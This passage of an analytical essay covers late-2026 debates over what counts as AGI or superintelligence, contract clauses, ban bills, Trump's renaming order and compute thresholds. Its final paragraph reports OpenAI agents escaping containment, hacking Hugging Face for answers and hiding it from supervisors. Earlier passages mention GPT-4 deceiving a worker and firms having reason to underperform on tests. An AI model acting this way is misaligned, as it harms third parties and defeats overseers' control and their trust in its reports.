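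The result shocked even people who followed the field closely. According to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express, the mathematician Terence Tao thought in October that nobody could expect a solution before 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), wrote that a week earlier forecasters had still expected one in 2035. He also pointed out that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Because the problem was chosen beforehand, it is harder for a sceptic to suspect, as one could with earlier proofs, that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

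### "Superintelligence is arriving"

Two days after the proof, Alexandr Wang of Meta published his statement that superintelligence was arriving. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised, and that if AI can solve it, a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back in other fields. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his list of the remaining obstacles: "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". He also thinks AI should soon be able to automate AI research, because that research is much less demanding than proving the hypothesis.

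Wang supports this with the precedent of OpenAI's o3 model, which in December 2024 began solving the hardest problems in a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Raj (2026) explains in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang thought those problems already required more intellectual ability than most people need for their everyday work. Yet Wang says the models needed about two more years of progress on know-how and practical execution to become capable general assistants. The precedent suggests that the remaining gaps can take years to close, even if they aren't gaps in intelligence.

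The argument also assumes that the tasks hardest for people are hardest for machines, but AI's jagged capabilities give good reason to doubt this. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every attempt. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, and he fears that this includes making AI better at improving AI. He may be right, but there is rarely a definite test for a negotiation or a clinical judgement.

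Elon Musk went further than Wang. On 22 November he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," and welcomed his readers to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post, although he had praised the Riemann proof the day before.

Yann LeCun replied that this would be "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", because AI still couldn't drive a car in all conditions. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him as saying that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Musk's companies have billions of hours of training data. LeCun added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

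Even if all 17 years of the teenager's life count as training, as one commenter argued, they contain only about 100,000 waking hours, so on LeCun's figures the machine has had at least 10,000 times as much experience. Another commenter pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and claimed that they drive better than people. LeCun's example is therefore better evidence that machines learn inefficiently than that they drive badly. It also matters less to definitions that cover only cognitive tasks.

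In July, Gary Marcus had answered earlier claims by Musk and Altman with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, which went through several meanings of "singularity" and denied that any of them applied. He argued that people could still switch AI off, hadn't merged with it as Kurzweil expects, and could still look into the future. No machine far surpassed people at everything, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. Marcus also cited companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again.

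The rehiring is weak evidence about AI's ability, since an employer may bring people back because AI costs too much or customers dislike it. Marcus was also writing before Astra and the Riemann proof. The proof weakens his point about foresight, because experts' forecasts were off by at least nine years. It barely affects his point about Good, who required superiority in all intellectual activities.

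### The definitions applied

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest systems of late 2026.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Language models had this breadth by 2023 |
| OpenAI's charter | Not met | Too much supervision needed, and no evidence of outperforming people at most valuable work |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Cannot be judged | No agreed task list or pass mark |
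| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not met | Last published score 57 out of 100, with zero for storing memories |
| Chollet | Not met | Efficient at closed puzzles, but people still learn some skills from far less experience |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Cannot be judged | None of the results above comes from its four tests |
| HLMI | Not met | Includes every physical task |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Not met | Far ahead in some fields, unreliable in others |
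| Google DeepMind's superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Not met | At most one or two problems solved at this level, when it requires virtually all |

The verdict on the ten-ability test is the most likely to be out of date, because it is based on GPT-5's score. But after Astra's release, Infobae still listed long-term memory and continual learning among the missing abilities.

Whether Astra meets Chollet's definition depends partly on whether driving and other physical skills count. If they don't, the main evidence against it is its lack of lasting learning and its score with the standard harness. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

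The last row is less one-sided than it looks. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis throughout the 2010s without proving it, and The New Indian Express reports that Alpöge and Claude needed a month. This is close to a real test of the definition, but an imperfect one, because a human expert chose the approach and probably far fewer than tens of thousands of people were working on the problem.

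### Was Vinge right?

Vinge predicted in March 1993 that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years. If he meant a method ready to use, he was wrong. The leading model in March 2023 was GPT-4, and nobody knew how to turn it into a superhuman mind.

If "means" covers the basic technology, Vinge could fairly say that the means existed in 2023, provided that language models go on to become superhuman mainly through more computing power and training. He couldn't say so if the decisive step turns out to be a later invention, such as a way for models to keep learning. He also wrote that the human era would end "shortly after". It hadn't ended by December 2026, but he didn't specify how soon he meant.

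Vinge's stronger prediction, that somebody would create greater-than-human intelligence by 2023, failed unless superiority at a single task counts. He can't have meant that, because he mentioned in the same essay that programs could already play chess better than almost all humans, and he plainly didn't think the singularity had begun.

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is still open. Nothing has yet met the strict definition in his 2007 talk. The systems of late 2026 also fall short of his looser 1993 wording, because they are still unreliable on long projects. Eli Lifland's estimates imply that superintelligence will arrive just after the window closes, while Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier dates could fall inside it.

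Of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, human-computer teams have the best claim to have succeeded already. In 2026 a mathematician and a language model together proved a result that no person had managed to prove in 167 years. If the team counts as one intelligence, it was superhuman at that task. But Vinge expected the users themselves to become superhuman, and Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Obtaining a result beyond his abilities doesn't mean that his own intelligence had increased. Goertzel's experience of doing his usual work faster is closer to amplification, though it resembles Vinge's weak superhumanity at most.

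Vinge also described what people would see if the singularity weren't coming, and most of those signs haven't appeared. Hardware hasn't levelled off. The computing power a dollar buys still doubles roughly every 20 months, according to the figures Genewein and colleagues use. Companies want all the computing power they can get, and AI writes much of the software, so the software failures Vinge feared in 2007 haven't left faster machines without a use.

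The other sign was that nothing would ever "wake up" and no intellectual runaway would start. There is no agreed test for whether a computer is awake. AI does speed up AI research, but there is no good evidence that the process can sustain itself without people and ever more computers. So neither the failure Vinge described nor the runaway has happened.

Vinge expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers involved, and the Riemann proof surprised nearly everyone. He also wrote that people would be in "the Post-Human era" a month or two after the singularity. If Musk was right in November 2026 and Vinge was right about the speed, the change should be obvious early in 2027.

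## What happens when these words enter contracts and law?

### The AGI clause

For several years, part of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on whether AGI existed. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained a licence to only the technology that OpenAI built before AGI. OpenAI's board decided when a system met the definition of AGI in the company's charter. OpenAI excluded AGI from the licence because it didn't want investors to control a technology that it believed should benefit everyone.

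The clause let OpenAI's board cut off the company's largest investor by declaring that a system met a vague standard. OpenAI could gain from an early declaration, while Microsoft would have preferred a late one or none. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profit its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

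A sum of money is more definite than "most economically valuable work", but this test still required judgement. It concerned the capability to generate profit, so somebody would have had to forecast a system's earnings while OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. The answer would also have depended on OpenAI's competitors, because if several companies had built equally capable systems and cut their prices, perhaps none of them would have made $100 billion.

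Under terms OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner.

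The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, because OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of its own claim. But the companies didn't announce who would sit on it or which definition it would use. Experts disagree about what counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have been AGI for years, while François Chollet looks for efficient learning, which they still lack. The choice of panelists might therefore have decided the verdict in advance.

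In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft largely gave up on tying their contract terms to AGI. A new agreement fixed OpenAI's payments to Microsoft until 2030, whatever progress its technology made, and capped the total. The companies can tell when 2030 arrives without having to judge what AI can do. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products until 2032 but lost its exclusive rights. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" that September, his statement therefore didn't end OpenAI's payments or Microsoft's licence.

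### What would a ban on superintelligence cover?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Yudkowsky's definition.

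People can sign a statement like this without agreeing on borderline cases, because misreading it carries no criminal penalty. A criminal law has to be more precise, and American courts can strike one down if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released earlier that month, define artificial superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition is banned:

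- it equals or surpasses human thinking over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or somebody could easily modify it to do so;
- it is capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by bringing down the US government or weakening it.

Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

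The first half of this definition is much easier to meet than any definition of superintelligence researchers use. A machine only has to match humans, the sponsors don't specify which humans, and a broad range need not be a majority. Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", is arguably stricter. The bill may therefore ban AGI under the name of superintelligence.

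It might also ban models that already exist. In OpenAI's test of 44 occupations, GPT-5.2 usually matched or beat experienced professionals, and a prosecutor could argue that it therefore matches humans across a broad range of tasks. The company's lawyers could reply that the assignments were already well specified, and that newer models still fail most of the long workflows in AutomationBench. Both sides would be right about the tests, so a court would have to decide which tasks count under the law.

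Replacing "a broad range" with "most domains" would help less than it seems to, because somebody would still have to list the domains and decide whether medicine, for example, counts as one or fifty. GPT-5 earned full marks in only two of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, so it would not match a human in most of them. But a model released a few months later might pass if the domains were the occupations on OpenAI's list.

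The phrase "easily be modified" could make a model illegal even if it falls short of the legal standard on its own, because a developer may be able to raise its performance substantially by changing its harness, the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The second half of the definition covers dangerous systems, whatever their general ability. A program that could only break into computers would not meet any definition of AGI, but if it could shut down the federal government's networks, it might count as able to undermine the government. It is less clear that this would amount to disempowering humanity. A system's ability to carry out such a plan also depends on what it can access. The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer but dangerous with a bank account, an internet connection and thousands of copies of itself.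 Nobody can safely test these abilities fully, so officials would have to infer them from simulations and smaller experiments.

Sanders had described the bill's purpose slightly differently. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives the aim as stopping companies from building machines that humans cannot control. The second half of the definition fits that aim fairly well, but the first half doesn't mention control, so it could ban a very capable machine that always obeyed.

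An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, combines similar ideas more narrowly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. To count as artificial superintelligence under the bill, a system must meet three conditions or be easy to modify so that it meets them all. It must operate effectively by itself for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed humans across most domains or tasks, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, but it would not ban systems that meet the definition.

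The table applies these definitions to four systems. The last two are imaginary.

| System | 2025 Statement | Sanders and Casar, broad ability | Sanders and Casar, disempowerment | Hawley and Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | No | No | No | No |
| The best language models of late 2026 | No | Arguably | No clear evidence | Probably not |
| A program that only hacks, but could shut down government networks | No | No | Arguably | No |
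| A machine that equals the best specialist in every field | No | Yes | Depends on its access | Probably |

Language models probably fail Hawley and Blumenthal's definition because they still need supervision on long projects. The machine in the last row would be as good as the best AI engineers, so it could presumably modify itself if it had access to its own code. The Statement's description excludes it because it equals the best people but doesn't outperform them. The two groups that want a ban therefore disagree about the most capable machine in the table.

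Sanders and Casar may not intend to ban today's chatbots. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. But a separate provision would pause the development of advanced AI until the new agency had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. This would limit the damage from a vague definition, because a company could learn the agency's view before spending years on a system. It would also give the agency much of the power to decide what the ban means.

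The bill also addresses an objection Vinge raised in 1993, that a ban merely lets somebody else get there first. It would have the United States seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

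### How all AI became "Super Intelligence"

While Sanders and Casar were proposing to ban superintelligence, President Donald Trump was giving almost the same name to all artificial intelligence. On 19 September he asked his followers on social media to choose among "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. Three days later, at the United Nations, he announced a fourth name, "Super Intelligence", because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he then held another online vote, in which "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

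Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text, which has three main parts:

- Federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes, as far as the law permits. They need not rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants.
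- For now, the new name covers exactly the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence.
- Within 60 days, the president's science adviser must propose a new legal definition to him.

The order borrows a very broad definition from the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*). It covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter that learns from examples and a program that recommends films both fit this description. All four systems in the table above would therefore count as "Super Intelligence", including the one that falls far short of every definition of superintelligence.

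The reasons Trump gives in the order concern a much narrower category, "frontier systems", meaning the most capable models. He says these do much more than imitate human intelligence, and that they help people achieve what was previously impossible. In a fact sheet that MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes, the White House similarly argues that the new name conveys "the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". That might be a good reason to rename the most capable models, but it doesn't apply to simpler systems such as spam filters.

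Trump told an audience that day, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful." But "artificial" can also mean made by people, as in an artificial heart, which is neither fake nor weak. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

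The new legal definition could have larger effects than the name. The definition that Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, proposes has to reflect the capabilities Trump describes in the order, so it might cover only the most advanced systems. Agencies would then need another word for everything else, and the order discourages them from using the obvious one. If he keeps the broad definition instead, the legal meaning would still not match the reasons for the name.

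Only Congress can change the statute. If it did, every law that relies on the current definition could cover different products, as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) expects the review to look at laws on AI research and standards, including the CHIPS and Science Act. The 60 days ended on 28 November. Trump didn't require anyone to publish the draft, and no draft seems to have become public by early December.

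### Who uses the new name?

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to the federal order a day later with one of his own. His order, quoted in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, requires state agencies to keep using the term "Artificial Intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. The preamble says that a change of name cannot distract people from his opponents' "impotent and craven failure" to deal with the technology's risks. The order settles only what state agencies call the technology, although the governor's office's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), said it would "actually define" artificial intelligence.

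On the same day, Newsom signed several laws that are likely to matter more. One bars employers in California from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss a worker. A company that operates there may now have to call the same software "AI" when it writes to the state and "SI" when it writes to Washington. Wiley Rein warns of similar mismatches with international standards and companies' own compliance rules. Arnold & Porter advises companies that deal with the federal government to choose their words carefully, but to consider keeping the old terms when they cite existing laws and contracts.

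Federal agencies began to comply within weeks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its language. The Food and Drug Administration adopted the name on 16 November and explained that the change placed no new obligations on companies that submit information to it.

Private citizens have no duty to use the name either, though Trump has sometimes implied otherwise. On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, he complained that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". He claimed that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". He didn't say for whom, and the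 SEC had announced no formal change by the next day.

The SEC regulates companies that sell shares to the public, so it could not tell a television presenter what to say. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes how the SEC might issue guidance, or its staff could question companies that kept using the old term in their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could then sue, arguing that forcing them to use the government's language violates the First Amendment.

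Such a rule would also fit badly with the SEC's job of protecting investors from misleading statements. A company that sells software for sorting invoices would have to tell shareholders that its product used "Super Intelligence". An investor who knew the term's usual meaning might think the product was far more capable than it was.

Several commentators who usually support Republicans objected to the post. Brit Hume of Fox News argued that Americans should be free to choose their own words, and Daniel Horowitz called two more years of this "the path to losing all 50 states". In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) objects that the term already had a technical meaning.

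Elon Musk is the clearest example of an executive who has adopted the name. At a White House event, according to The Straits Times, he said "AI" and then corrected himself to "SI". He also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Signing a document with that title doesn't show that they use the term elsewhere. Zuckerberg's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving. He was still using the word in its older sense, since the government's definition covers email filters that have been in use for decades.

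Musk's announcement that month that "unequivocal super intelligence" had arrived is now ambiguous for the same reason. The claim was extraordinary and probably false if he used the term as researchers do, but true and trivial if he used it as the government does.

### The same word in two laws

The legal conflict is smaller than the two names suggest. Congress could pass the ban without making every spam filter illegal, because a court would apply the definition in the statute, and the executive order gives way wherever the law provides otherwise. Sanders and Casar also use the longer phrase "artificial superintelligence".

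People who don't read the definitions could still misunderstand what others want. A voter who hears that a senator wants to ban superintelligence might reasonably think of the "Super Intelligence" that answers questions on a government website. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the bill as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. That audience will be harder to measure if some poll respondents think the question is about their email software.

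International negotiations could run into a similar problem. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with China's president, Xi Jinping. Trump had just told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", using the word to mean AI as a whole. Negotiators could agree that "superintelligence" needed limits while one side meant a future machine and the other meant every chatbot. They would have to write out the definition each time, as the two people in the first section did when they disagreed about AGI.

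The White House accord is about a third group of systems. Its signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and an oversight committee of the board. They write that every company "training and deploying frontier models" should do the same. The accord's title is therefore much broader than its contents. The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter notes that regulators and courts sometimes treat such promises as the normal standard of care. If that happened, it would matter which systems the promises covered.

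### Rules based on measurements

Lawmakers can avoid these words by using a measurable quantity instead. The most common is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce the dangers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses the same figure to decide which developers must join its testing programme, but it also defines superintelligence in words.

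The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, from the number of chips and how long they will run. The developer doesn't have to decide whether a planned model will match humans in most domains. Regulators can check the figure against data centre records.

But compute is only a rough guide to ability, and it becomes less accurate over time. If algorithms improve as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below both thresholds. A fixed threshold would miss the new model even though the two were equally capable.

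Meanwhile, the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, so they could go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ calculations in less than two years. A growing number of ordinary models would cross a limit that lawmakers intended for a few exceptional ones. Raising the limit would reduce this problem but make the first one worse.

Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training, including how many copies of a model run at once. All the copies come from one training run, so a limit on training compute applies in the same way whether there is one copy or 50,000. A regulator who cared about the difference would also have to count the computers that run the model.

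The alternative is to test for particular dangerous abilities. The Sanders–Casar bill includes a version of this, since it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. These abilities are more directly connected to harm than training compute or general intelligence, since a model that helps a novice make a nerve agent is dangerous even if it is poor at most other tasks.

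Some of these abilities are easier to define than others. Researchers can measure how much a model helps with weapons by giving similar tasks to people with and without it, though they must still decide how skilled those people should be and whether they may use a search engine. Deception is a much less useful trigger unless the law specifies a level of ability. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker and claimed to have impaired vision so that the worker wouldn't suspect it was a machine. A law against any system that can deceive a human might have banned GPT-4, the leading chatbot of three years earlier.

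The result also depends on how well the testers bring out what a model can do. If a law had set a limit of 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been legal with the standard harness and illegal with the other. A company trying to stay below a limit would have a reason to test badly. A regulator could respond by requiring outside testers and the strongest available harness. That would reduce the problem, but somebody might still find a better harness after the model went on sale.

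Tests of ability also come late, because nobody can test a model before it exists. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. A rule that applied only once testers had found a dangerous ability would have taken effect after the break-in. A compute limit could have applied before training began, but nobody could have used it to predict what the agents would do.
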